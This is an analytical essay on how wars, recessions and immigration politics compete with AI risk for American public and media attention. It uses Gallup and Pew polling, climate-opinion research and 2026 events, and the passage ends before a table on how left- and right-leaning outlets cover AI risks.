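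By analogy, a war would most threaten borderline AI proposals. A government would respond to an AI accident that killed thousands of people regardless of other news, much as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to bring relief. But it might not open an inquiry into a near miss that happened in the first week of a war.

Slow harms get little news coverage even when there is no war. For every person killed by a volcano, about 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage to have the same chance of network news coverage. Job losses spread over several years resemble the food shortage. Catastrophic AI risk is at an even greater disadvantage, because the deaths people fear have not happened.

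The comparison has limits, because disaster relief is a quick decision that an ambassador can make alone, and few American voters will ever check on it. Eisensee and Strömberg think the media may have more influence over foreign policy than over domestic policy, because people know more about domestic matters from their own lives. A law on AI takes longer, and paid lobbyists on each side will follow it even without television coverage. But war is more dangerous to other issues than the Olympics are, because it also takes up officials' time.

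One finding supports attachment. The researchers looked for "disaster fatigue", but the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A related event can prepare editors for a story they would otherwise have ignored.

### The economy after September 11

The attacks of 2001 show how much attention a security crisis can take from even a major issue. The figures below, from Gallup's *Americans Increasingly Upbeat, but Still Think Country Is in a Recession* (2002), are percentages of adults who named each problem the country's most important.

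| Problem | Early Sep 2001 | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan 2002 | Feb | Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All economic problems | 39 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 33 | 40 | 29 |
| Terrorism | under 0.5 | 46 | 37 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| Education | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Crime and violence | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total of all answers | 125 | 108 | 116 | 128 | 109 | 130 | 122 |

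Mentions of economic problems halved within five weeks, even though about as many people thought the country was in a recession in October (49 percent) as in early September (51 percent). Americans did rate the economy somewhat better for a while after the attacks, which Gallup attributes to a general rally effect. A little of the drop may therefore have been optimism, but most of it looks like the attacks displacing the economy as a concern.

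Public attention to the economy took five months to return to its old level. It fell again in March, but attention to terrorism didn't rise that month, and the share of people who thought the economy was improving had jumped from 41 to 54 percent.

Smaller issues recovered less evenly. Healthcare was back by March and education had regained half of what it lost, but crime was still at 1 percent. Crime had been between 6 and 9 percent in every Gallup poll from May to early September, so it was not already fading when the attacks came. Layoffs and a recession brought attention back to the economy. An issue with no fresh news may stay low in the polls after a crisis, even after the crisis stops dominating them. AI companies release products often enough to keep AI from vanishing from the news, but that coverage would do less to sustain concerns about AI that product launches don't raise.

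People still cared about the economy after they stopped naming it unprompted. *Military and Foreign Policy Issues Fade Among Public's Priorities* (Moore, 2002) reports how many Americans called each issue "extremely important" for the president and Congress when an interviewer named it. For the economy, the share rose from 34 percent in January 2001 to 54 percent that October, when unprompted mentions had collapsed.

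Other domestic issues did worse in the same poll. The share of respondents rating education extremely important fell from 61 percent in June to 46 percent in October. Prescription drugs for older people fell from 49 to 37 percent, and a bill of rights for patients from 40 to 30. Respondents didn't have to choose between issues and could have rated them all extremely important. Some of the fall may have happened over the summer, but about as many people named education unprompted in early September as in June, so much of it probably followed the attacks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, worry about climate change held up while attention to it fell. The 2001 ratings suggest that a big enough security crisis can reduce both worry about an issue and attention to it.

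Public concern about terrorism faded over years. In June 2002 nearly half of Americans named terrorism, national security or fear of war as the country's top problem, and 30 percent did in July, according to Gallup's *Issues in the 2002 Election* (2002). Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) puts terrorism alone at 19 percent in September 2002, 11 percent in 2006 and 1 percent in 2010. But the war in Iraq was among the most common answers from 2003 to early 2008, so this decline didn't free all that attention for domestic issues.

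Few wars have this effect. Gillespie, in *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem*, reports that 50 to 60 percent of Americans named the Korean War as the most important problem in 1951 and the Vietnam War in 1967, but many fewer named the Gulf War in 1991. None of the more limited American military actions became a dominant problem. The 2001 figures are therefore a guide to the effect of an attack on American soil or a very large war, and they probably overstate how much attention a typical conflict would draw away from AI.

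### The war with Iran

The Iran war took a modest share of public attention compared with security concerns in 2001. When attention peaked in April, 8 percent of Americans named war in the Middle East and 5 percent named war in general, according to Gallup (2026). Together, those figures are about a fifth of the combined figure for terrorism, fear of war and national security in October 2001.

The 2026 war drew attention to the economy by raising gasoline prices, whereas the 2001 security crisis drew attention away from it. The share naming economic problems rose from 25 percent in February, before the war, to 37 percent in May, while the share who rated the economy excellent or good fell from 28 to 16 percent. Semafor's *Americans' concerns about energy prices spike, poll finds* (2026) reports that 13 percent called energy costs their family's main financial problem, the most since 2008,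 as the war pushed prices up.

Weekly polls suggest a slower decline in attention to the war than Gallup's monthly ones. In late March, Napolitan News Service (2026) announced that the war had displaced the economy as voters' main issue, based on the sum of three answers: Iran (14 percent), foreign policy (11) and war (4). The economy, at 23 percent, was still well ahead of Iran alone. In the same series, Iran stayed at 14 or 15 percent for seven weeks, then slipped to 12 in the last full week of April, when the economy rose to 29. The three war-related answers still totaled 25 percent that week.

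Interest also recovered, and by September Gallup's figure for war in the Middle East was almost back at its April level. An advocate who had waited for the war to leave the public agenda before starting an AI campaign would have had only a brief period that summer to launch it.

Other changes that spring may have had causes besides the war. Gallup found in March that Americans' average worry across 16 domestic issues was lower than a year earlier. But Republicans' worry had fallen sharply since a Republican president took office, which would have lowered the average even without the war.

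The best evidence on displacement is still the Bluesky study, in which Kalashi and colleagues compared reposts in four windows of about three months each, two before the war began and two after. They didn't measure AI separately, and most posts about AI policy would count as "other political".

The first two columns of the table show how each group's share of the average user's reposts changed, in percentage points, when the war began and in the following summer. The last column is the sum of the two changes.

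| Subject | Winter to spring | Spring to summer | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran war | +2.18 | −1.73 | +0.45 |
| Israel and Palestine | +0.30 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Russia and Ukraine | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Other political | −3.90 | −0.51 | −4.41 |
| Non-political | +1.50 | +2.43 | +3.93 |

When the war began, almost all of the lost attention came from other political topics, although users who turned most strongly to Iran also tended to cut back on non-political subjects. But Iran gained only 2.18 points in the spring, while other political topics lost 3.90, so the war can't explain the whole loss even if all of Iran's gain came from those topics. People were also moving toward non-political subjects.

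By the summer, attention to Iran had lost about four-fifths of its gain, but attention to other politics had fallen slightly further instead of recovering. If AI policy follows the same pattern, it won't automatically regain the attention it lost to a crisis when the crisis ends. That attention may go to sports or television instead.

The war also affected some audiences far more than others. Among people with an established interest in Ukraine, 86 percent changed their mix of subjects more when the war began than they had between the autumn and the winter. The figure was 78 percent among those with an established interest in Israel and Palestine, and 43 percent among all users. A small group that follows AI closely but pays little attention to wars might barely notice a new conflict, while people who follow AI because they are drawn to frightening world events might quickly switch to the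 war.

None of this shows what happened to news coverage of AI. To find out, a researcher would have to count AI stories in the same outlets for several months before and after February 28, and separate those that mention the war from those that don't. AI coverage varies with product launches, lawsuits and company earnings, so a fall in one week of March would mean very little.

The effect may also differ between national and local news. Courier-Herald's *Iran war highlights local news decline and necessity* (2026) quotes Tim Franklin, a journalism professor who once oversaw foreign bureaus, saying that much of the war coverage was thin. Many regional papers sent their own correspondents to earlier wars in the Middle East. Since then, newspapers have cut three-quarters of their jobs, and two large chains have dropped the Associated Press, which supplied much of their foreign news. A local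 paper that prints little about Iran still has room to cover a fight over a data center. The few national outlets that can afford to cover the war are also among those most likely to have reporters on AI, so the two subjects probably compete more for coverage there.

### What a war can carry

In October 2001, 6 percent of Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problem was losing personal freedoms because of the war, twice as many as named education. Nobody had given that answer in September, and Gallup recorded none in November or later that winter. Gallup may have started to put such answers under another category, but the case shows that a war can create attention for a related concern and that advocates may have little time to use it.

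The rise in concern about immigration lasted longer. In Moore's figures, the share calling it extremely important rose from 17 percent in January 2001 to 30 percent a year later, after foreign hijackers had carried out the September 11 attacks. Answers to Gallup's open question did not show this increase, as 2 percent named immigration in both August 2001 and January 2002.

AI can enter war news through false information. Three days into the Iran war, fake images and videos claiming that Iran was winning had over 21.9 million views on X, according to the monitoring service NewsGuard, cited in the Courier-Herald column. NewsGuard also found Google's AI-generated search summaries spreading Iranian hoaxes, so a reader who came for war news would have learned about an AI failure. As with data centers, the proposed solution depended on the larger subject. The column is about the decline of journalism,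 so its remedies are media literacy and a stronger press, not rules for AI companies.

Military use of AI connects war and AI risk more closely. In early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier setting limits on the armed forces. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the attack on Iran began the next day.

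The war's timing could have reduced or increased attention to the dispute. The first night of a war will displace a quarrel over contract terms from the front page. But the war also made the subject concrete, because readers could now ask what part AI was playing in strikes they had just seen. Comparing the number of articles that mention both Anthropic and Iran with the number on the dispute alone would help show which effect was larger.

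Suppose the war did make military AI prominent. A senator who wants limits could argue that a human should approve every target, because software makes mistakes and a mistaken strike kills people within seconds. Her opponent could reply that soldiers already under fire need the best tools, and that a company which withholds them puts lives at risk. Both would be using the war to talk about AI, so a pollster measuring salience would record the same gain whichever of them was winning. The senator's rule would also leave most of catastrophic AI risk unaddressed, because it doesn't cover how companies train or test the models.

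### Rivalry with China

The contest with China works in the same way but lasts longer than most wars. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, largely to slow military development there. These restrictions limit AI, but only in another country. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration used the same rivalry to argue for fewer regulations and faster construction at home.

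If people see AI as a race in which the main danger is that China gets ahead, a pause in American development looks like help for China, however careful the reasons for it. Advocates of limits therefore have to change how people define the problem as well as gain attention. They can argue that a system nobody controls would threaten both countries, or that China could steal a powerful model from a company with poor security. The security argument is easier to make to a defence committee, but it leads to guards and encryption, which a company could adopt without slowing down.

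Rivalry between governments can still draw public attention to an agreement between them. On Eisensee and Strömberg's list, one of the two heaviest news days of 1972 was President Nixon's visit to Moscow, where he signed SALT I, a treaty package that limited nuclear weapons. The two governments were still rivals, but they shared a danger that each could explain to its own public, and their meeting gave the networks a dramatic event to film. A summit on AI could offer the same kind of story, but many people still have no clear picture of what losing control of an AI system would involve, whereas most people in 1972 already understood what a nuclear weapon did.

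How much attention a war draws to AI also depends on the kind of war. News organisations could report most of the fighting in Iran without mentioning AI, but a war over Taiwan would draw attention to AI immediately because factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips. That attention would mainly be on AI as a problem of supply and military advantage.

Linking an issue to security also affects which party voters trust to handle it. In January 2002, 65 percent of Americans thought Republicans would handle military matters better and 24 percent preferred Democrats, while Democrats led by 17 points on Social Security and Medicare. If voters come to see AI as a defence issue, they may judge AI proposals by which party they trust with the armed forces. The same proposal could attract different supporters if it were presented as a protection for workers.

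## Recession and rising prices

The largest shift in Gallup's polls this century came from a recession. In January 2008, 38 percent of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. By February 2009, a few months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, 86 percent did, according to the long series in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Gallup counts each person once in this figure, however many economic problems they mention.

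In every Gallup poll from March 2008 to August 2013, more than 50 percent of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. The figure didn't return to 38 percent until August 2014, five years after the recession officially ended. If a similar recession began in early 2027, economic problems could still dominate the polls at the end of 2030.

Wars haven't held attention for nearly as long. Terrorism lost about half its share of answers within two months of its peak in October 2001. As the invasion of Iraq approached, the share naming the economy fell from 46 percent in February 2003 to 38 percent in early March. It was back up to 48 percent in a poll that began on April 7, while American troops were fighting in Baghdad, and reached 52 percent in May. The war dropped out of the most common answers in 2008, although American troops stayed until 2011. The financial crisis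 probably helped to displace it, but a fall in violence in Iraq may also have contributed.

Economic trouble doesn't always produce a peak like the one in 2009. The table shows the percentage of Americans who named any economic problem during four episodes.

| Episode | Before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com bust and 2001 recession | 22 (Jan 2001) | 52 (May 2003) | 16 (Dec 2006) |
| Financial crisis | 16 (Jul 2007) | 86 (Feb 2009) | 38 (Aug 2014) |
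| Pandemic recession | 10 (Jan 2020) | 19 (late May 2020) | 9 (Jul 2020) |
| Inflation after the pandemic | 9 (Jan 2021) | 46 (Oct 2022) | 24 (Sep 2025) |

During the pandemic recession, unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, higher than it got after the 2008 financial crisis, yet fewer than one American in five named an economic problem. Government payments replaced much of the lost income, and people who had lost their jobs could name the virus, which Gallup doesn't count as an economic problem. People seem to name whatever they blame for a downturn, so they might name AI if they blamed it for one.

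Inflation raised economic concern more slowly and to a lower peak than the financial crisis did. But the share naming economic problems has stayed at or above 24 percent since the 2022 peak, while in 2019 it never exceeded 15 percent.

### What the financial crisis did to climate concern

Climate change is the closest precedent for what a recession might do to public attention to AI risk, because its worst effects also lie in the future while the cost of preventing them comes now. Gallup figures in The Journalist's Resource show that 26 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2004, 41 percent in 2007 and 28 percent in 2010. NCEL's *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, a policy note for American state legislators, reports that the share who thought global warming was happening also fell, from about 71 percent in 2008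 to 57 percent in 2010.

Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, attributed the fall in concern to unemployment. They compared American states, which the recession hit at different times and with different severity. When unemployment rose in a state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were also less likely to think global warming was happening and less likely to support policies against it. Comparing states helps rule out causes that affected the whole country, such as the leak of climate scientists' emails in late 2009.

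National unemployment rose by about three percentage points between the surveys that recorded the 14-point drop in belief. If unemployment had caused the whole drop, each additional point of unemployment would have reduced belief by roughly four to five points. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because other things that could affect belief also changed in those years.

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal reached a similar conclusion in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), using more than thirty years of American polls as well as European surveys. They argued that party politics, media coverage and the weather could not explain the suddenness or timing of the fall in concern, and that economic insecurity was the most likely cause. Their later review, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, describes concern as rising and falling with the business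 cycle and attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people adjust their other beliefs to suit an urgent need. For example, someone who needs the local coal plant to stay open may start to doubt climate science.

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz challenged this account in *Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2017). They surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011, so they could see whose views had changed. People whose own finances or local economy had deteriorated were no more likely than others to stop believing in climate change or to give it a lower priority. The changes matched political cues more closely. NCEL reports that people's views moved with the environmental voting record of their representative in Congress.

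This is good evidence that losing a job or living among people who had lost theirs was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence about the national economy, because people in counties with no layoffs still watched a year of news about layoffs. If that news made everyone somewhat less interested in the climate, the hardest-hit counties would look no different from the least affected. Scruggs and Benegal's later review also finds that people's own employment and income have only limited effects.

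The link with voting records could run in both directions. Voters may follow their representative, but a district turning against climate policy may also elect someone new, as dozens of districts did in 2010. A recession also gives politicians reasons to change what they tell voters. Calling a climate bill a job-killer, for example, is more persuasive when one worker in ten is unemployed.

Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tested several explanations together in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), using data from 2002 to 2010. They found that the state of the economy and cues from political leaders had the largest effects, which suggests that both explanations could be at least partly right.

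The best-supported finding is that recessions reduce attention to a risk. Kahn and Kotchen observed this effect in what people searched for, while Mildenberger and Leiserowitz asked about beliefs and priorities instead. The evidence that unemployment alone makes people stop believing in a risk is much weaker, and Sisco and colleagues' finding that worry about climate change did not fall in 2020, despite mass unemployment during the pandemic, counts against it. A deep recession would therefore probably reduce attention to AI risk, but whether it reduced support for AI rules would depend heavily on what politicians said about them.

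### The economy in late 2026

Americans' economic concerns in late 2026 were mostly about prices. In August, 38 percent told Gallup that the country's most important problem was economic, the same share as in January 2008. Gallup also recorded 38 percent in September 2022, October 2023 and March 2025, and no recession followed, so the figure is a weak sign of a coming recession. In September 2026 the share was 31 percent, and far more people named the cost of living or fuel than unemployment.

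Even so, Gallup describes economic confidence as the weakest since 2022, with Americans more pessimistic about both current conditions and the economy's direction. In April, Gallup's *Affordability Still Dominates Americans' Financial Worries* found that a record 55 percent thought their finances were getting worse. High prices were the main financial problem for 31 percent of families, down from a peak of 41 percent in 2024.

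Official figures from the autumn also pointed to rising prices more than a recession. Inflation rose again in October, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The Greek financial site bankingnews.gr reported in *Απώλειες στη Wall με «βαρίδια» τεχνολογία και θέσεις εργασίας ΗΠΑ* (2026) that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November. The government's monthly estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so this figure means hiring had stalled but doesn't show that employment was falling. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports that job openings rose in October and manufacturing was close to a four-year high.

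Voters' concern about the economy also depends on who is president. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republican candidates' supporters who called the economy very important fell from 92 percent in 2022, under a Democratic president, to 82 percent in 2026. Among Democratic candidates' supporters, the share rose from 65 to 88 percent. A recession before 2029 might affect Democratic voters' attention less than the 2008 crisis affected the country's, because so many of them already consider the economy very important.

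Economic problems lead lists of public concerns in other countries too. Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 107 countries in which a median of 23 percent named the economy as the main domestic problem and 10 percent named work, including unemployment.

AI was an issue in the midterm campaign despite high prices, because data centers let candidates connect it with electricity bills. Worry about those bills gives families a reason to oppose data centers. Unemployment would change that argument, because a family that has just lost an electrician's wages has a reason to want one built.

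### A recession with no link to AI

An oil shock could cause a recession by itself. So could the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, if it raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. The Business Times reports that in early December 2026 traders thought a rate rise that month was almost certain.

AI would then be in much the same position as climate change in 2008. Reporters would cover layoffs and foreclosures, and few of those stories would need to mention AI. A think tank's report on deceptive models would compete with a bank failure for the same reporters. The drop in attention would be too small to show in Gallup's open question, but it might show in web searches, as it did for climate change.

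Economic worries might still have some connection with AI, because people would still be paying for electricity. But the argument over data centers would change. In October 2026, 61 percent of registered voters told Pew Research Center that they disliked leaders who supported building data centers near them, and only 8 percent liked such leaders. The remaining 31 percent were indifferent, and that share was 42 percent among those who backed Republican candidates. Hardly anyone named unemployment as the main problem at the time. In Harwood, North Dakota, local leaders defeated a proposed restriction on development by warning about lost revenue, and the same warning would probably persuade more people in a recession.

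### A recession blamed on automation

If unemployment rose to 8 percent in 2028 and several large employers said that AI had allowed them to cut staff, many people would see AI as a threat to their own jobs. Job losses would also be easier to show on television than a deceptive model, because a producer could interview, for example, an accountant whose employer had replaced her with software.

This could happen even if AI weren't the real cause. An executive may prefer telling shareholders that AI has made workers unnecessary to admitting that customers have stopped buying. ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found around two-thirds of executive teams at major American companies already discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence of productivity gains. Unions and politicians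 would also have reasons to accept the explanation, since it gives voters someone to blame.

The 2020 polls suggest that many people would name AI itself as the problem, though Gallup might record some of their answers as unemployment.

More public attention to AI might not help pass costly safety rules. For example, Congress might be considering one bill to extend unemployment benefits and pay for retraining, and another to require companies to let independent testers examine a powerful model for six months before its release. The first would send money to people who have just lost their jobs, while the second would address a danger that most voters have never seen and would not bring back any jobs. Employers would say that any new cost means more layoffs, and members of Congress would be reluctant to test that claim with an election approaching.

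The testing bill could still gain some allies, because delaying model releases might also slow the automation that people were angry about. A union might support it for that reason alone. A recession blamed on automation could strengthen support for some costly rules, especially those that make replacing workers more expensive. Rules aimed at catastrophic AI risk would benefit only if their supporters could explain how the rules would help employment.

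### A recession caused by a fall in AI investment

AI companies could also cause a recession by spending less. According to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal* and Axios, falling share prices make it harder for companies to raise money, so they postpone data centers. Chipmakers, power companies and equipment suppliers then lose orders and revenue, so they invest less too.

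Investors had a scare of this kind in November 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, had reached a record on October 6, but many AI shares were falling well before the midterms, and they fell much faster after the election. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that on Thursday, November 5, the Nasdaq 100 was down 5.9 percent and on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, was down 9 percent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a 4.4 percent fall in the wider S&P 500.

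Both reports linked the fall to the election. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, and UBS analysts estimated that pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028. But Reuters noted that smaller data center companies had found it harder to borrow since interest rates rose in late summer. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their market value since October 6. The election can't explain most of that loss unless investors had already guessed the result, but it better explains why the worst days came in early November.

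Reporters gave more causes as the month went on. The Associated Press reported in *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) that the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent on November 20 and the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) said the midterms had shown that voters "are not fans of artificial intelligence". The article also described Nvidia's leadership crisis and investors' doubts about profits. By November 25, CNA was also citing new tariffs, higher inflation and growing concern about debt.

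Stocks soon recovered part of the loss. According to ANI, the S&P 500 gained 5.7 percent in the last week of November and finished the month down 3.1 percent, still 7.3 percent higher than at the start of the year. The Nasdaq fell by more than 2 percent again on December 4, bankingnews.gr reports. The losses did not amount to a recession, but for a month AI was one of the main subjects of financial news, and the coverage was largely about cost, debt and uncertain profits.

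Defining the problem this way leads to different remedies. According to The Standard, the European Central Bank has warned that debt in the AI industry is opaque and that many of the companies own shares in each other or depend on each other's promises. A regulator who takes this warning seriously will ask for clearer accounts and limits on borrowing, and could get both without learning anything about whether a model is dangerous.

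Earlier crashes led to new financial rules. After the dot-com bust and a series of accounting frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. After the financial crisis it passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a long and costly set of rules for banks, in a month when 64 percent of Americans named an economic problem. Recessions evidently don't make all costly rules impossible, though a major climate bill that passed the House in 2009 never got a vote in the Senate. Voters may welcome costly rules for an industry they blame for the crash, as long as the rules seem to deal with what went wrong.

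Safety rules for AI models would be harder to connect to the crash, and companies could say that regulation had helped to cause it. They could cite Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, which lists a possible data center slowdown from tougher AI regulation among investors' concerns. A senator with a half-built data center in her state would want construction to restart. Most Americans own some shares, often through a retirement account, and might see a new rule as a threat to their savings.

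A crash could also make people doubt that AI was ever powerful enough to be dangerous. This would be a mistake, because share prices reflect expected profits, not what models can do. Internet use kept growing after the dot-com bust ruined many of the companies that had invested in it. But it is easier to say that the industry promised a revolution and lost people's money than to explain that AI systems can be unprofitable and still hard to control. Motivated reasoning would help this simpler story spread among people who needed the industry to recover.

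A recession might have several causes. If the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to control prices, it would slow the economy and make data centers more expensive to finance. Employers short of money could then cut staff and attribute the cuts to AI. A union could blame automation, an AI company could blame regulation, and an economist could blame interest rates, each with some evidence. The explanation voters believed would largely determine how much attention AI received and which rules people wanted.

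## Immigration and party conflict

Immigration can hold public attention without a crisis at the border. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that 14 percent of voters in CNN's November 3 exit poll chose immigration as their top concern. Only 4 percent chose foreign policy, although the war with Iran had begun just eight months earlier. The economy (39 percent) and democracy (32 percent) ranked highest. The six published answers add up to 100 percent, so CNN's list apparently did not include AI.

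Most Americans were not especially worried about illegal immigration that year. In March, Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* ranked it among the issues that worried Americans least. In April, Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) found that fewer people called it a very big problem than at the start of President Trump's second term. Yet 14 percent named immigration in answer to Gallup's open question in March. An issue can stay prominent if a minority cares about it intensely and politicians keep raising it.

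### Why politicians keep raising it

The political scientist John Petrocik argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996) that voters trust each party more on certain problems because of its record and the groups that support it. A party "owns" an issue when that trust lasts. Suppose a voter trusts Republicans on the border and Democrats on healthcare. A Republican candidate can win her vote without changing her mind about either issue, as long as she is thinking about the border when she votes. He therefore has a reason to talk about the border even when little is happening there.

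Petrocik also described a short-term "lease" on an issue, which a party gets when its opponents are in office and things go badly. By September 2026 the Democrats seemed to have a lease on immigration. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which they led by seven points on immigration, which had favored Republicans in recent years. Both parties then had reasons to raise the issue. In October, 72 percent of Republican candidates' supporters told Pew Research Center that immigration was very important to their vote. So did 53 percent of Democratic candidates' supporters, 17 points more than in 2022.

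Leaders can also gain by leaving a dispute unresolved. In early 2024 Trump, then a candidate, urged Republican senators to reject a bipartisan border bill, and most of them did. Passing it might have weakened one of his best arguments against the Democrats. In a Gallup poll that February, a record 28 percent of Americans named immigration as the country's top problem. Most of the interviews took place after senators had rejected the bill, although a historic influx of migrants in late 2023 had also raised concern.

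Some culture-war issues get a lot of campaign attention even though few voters rank them highly. Policies on gay, lesbian and transgender people ranked last among Pew's 16 issues in 2026, with 23 percent of voters calling them very important. In 2024, Trump's campaign spent heavily on an advertisement attacking Kamala Harris over medical care for transgender prisoners. A candidate can benefit from raising a minor issue if it makes the opponent look out of touch.

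Party conflict also creates news. An immigration raid may lead to a protest, then a lawsuit, a governor's objection and a reply from the White House. Each is a new event to report, and reporters can easily find people on both sides to quote.

### The rise and fall of early 2026

Republicans and Democrats both contributed to the doubling of immigration mentions between January and February 2026, as these percentages from Gallup's February report and May tables show.

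| Named immigration as the top problem | January | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19 | 32 | 17 |
| Independents | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Democrats | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| All adults | 10 | 20 | 8 |

In January, federal agents killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during immigration enforcement operations. Trump then sent his border adviser, Tom Homan, to take over the operation in Minneapolis. Gallup thinks the resulting attention to enforcement probably contributed to the increase. Good died on January 7, while Gallup was conducting interviews, and Pretti died on January 24, a week after they ended, so the January poll covered only the beginning of the dispute.

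Among people who named immigration, Republicans mostly talked about illegal immigration, border security and crime, while Democrats criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the treatment of immigrants. Gallup counted both kinds of answer as immigration. A dispute between the parties can therefore raise an issue's salience quickly, because a policy's supporters and opponents add to the same total.

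The war and the economy gained attention as immigration lost it, and fuel prices seem to have replaced immigration for some Republicans. In May, 10 percent of Republicans named fuel prices, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. In February, fewer than half a percent of all adults had. The share of Democrats naming the government also fell, from 44 to 36 percent, so they didn't simply redirect their anger from ICE to the president. Gallup interviewed only about 300 people from each party, so small differences between the groups mean little.

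Immigration kept a substantial share of public attention even during the war. Between 9 and 11 percent of voters named it in every weekly Napolitan News Service (2026) poll from March 9 to April 9. No comparable group names AI month after month.

### Where AI stands between the parties

Voters do not clearly prefer either party on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51 percent of voters said Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent said Republicans. In September, Republicans led by 42 to 40 percent in the *New York Times*/Siena poll, their only lead on any issue it covered. Both gaps are within the margin of error. Only 3 percent of voters expressed no preference in the first poll, compared with 18 percent in the second, which suggests that many people have only a weak preference.

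Voters in another poll, by NBC News, did not trust either party to deal adequately with the problems AI will create, The Washington Times (2026) reported in March. Few Americans in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought either party had an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Democrats did better on data centers. An exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power showed them with a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The result serves Climate Power's interests, but it also fits Petrocik's theory, because Democrats campaigned on the part of AI where they had an advantage and said less about the rest.

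Democratic voters also care more about AI in general. Pew found a 20-point gap between the two parties' supporters (54 to 34 percent), but that is ordinary for a voting issue. The gap is about as large on immigration, which Republicans care about more, and far larger on climate and the environment (51 points).

The parties agree more on what the government should do. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans, including most supporters of both parties, want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. But about three-quarters of Democrats say AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans also put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on environmental harm.

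Pew figures in Mahoning Matters show that 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. Republicans were at about the same level, judging by their other answers. But some attitudes to AI were becoming more partisan. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris poll in May 2026, described a new split over AI companies, which both parties had viewed similarly in 2024. In the same survey, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year (Axios, 2026). This suggests that Trump's support for the technology may be reassuring some Republicans.

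*Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of race in American politics by the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson, describes how such a split can become permanent. Neither party clearly stood for civil rights in the 1950s. In 1964 President Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, which his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, had voted against. The leaders' positions diverged first. Activists and ordinary voters then noticed the difference, and over time some changed parties because of it. Carmines and Stimson stress that most issues never produce a lasting split between the parties.

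AI had not met the main condition by late 2026, because neither party's leaders agreed among themselves. Trump wanted rapid development, but Rothschild describes other Republicans as more nuanced and Democrats as lacking a unified position. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centers before the election. The AI industry also has reasons to keep the parties from taking opposite sides. The political groups affiliated with Leading the Future backed candidates from both parties, which Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One sees as a way to avoid strict rules whoever wins.

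### What left- and right-leaning outlets cover

People who agree that AI is risky may think so because they have read about different risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms described in online articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The American part covers 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, which the researchers grouped by political bias using ratings from a fact-checking website. The table gives the percentage of articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several.

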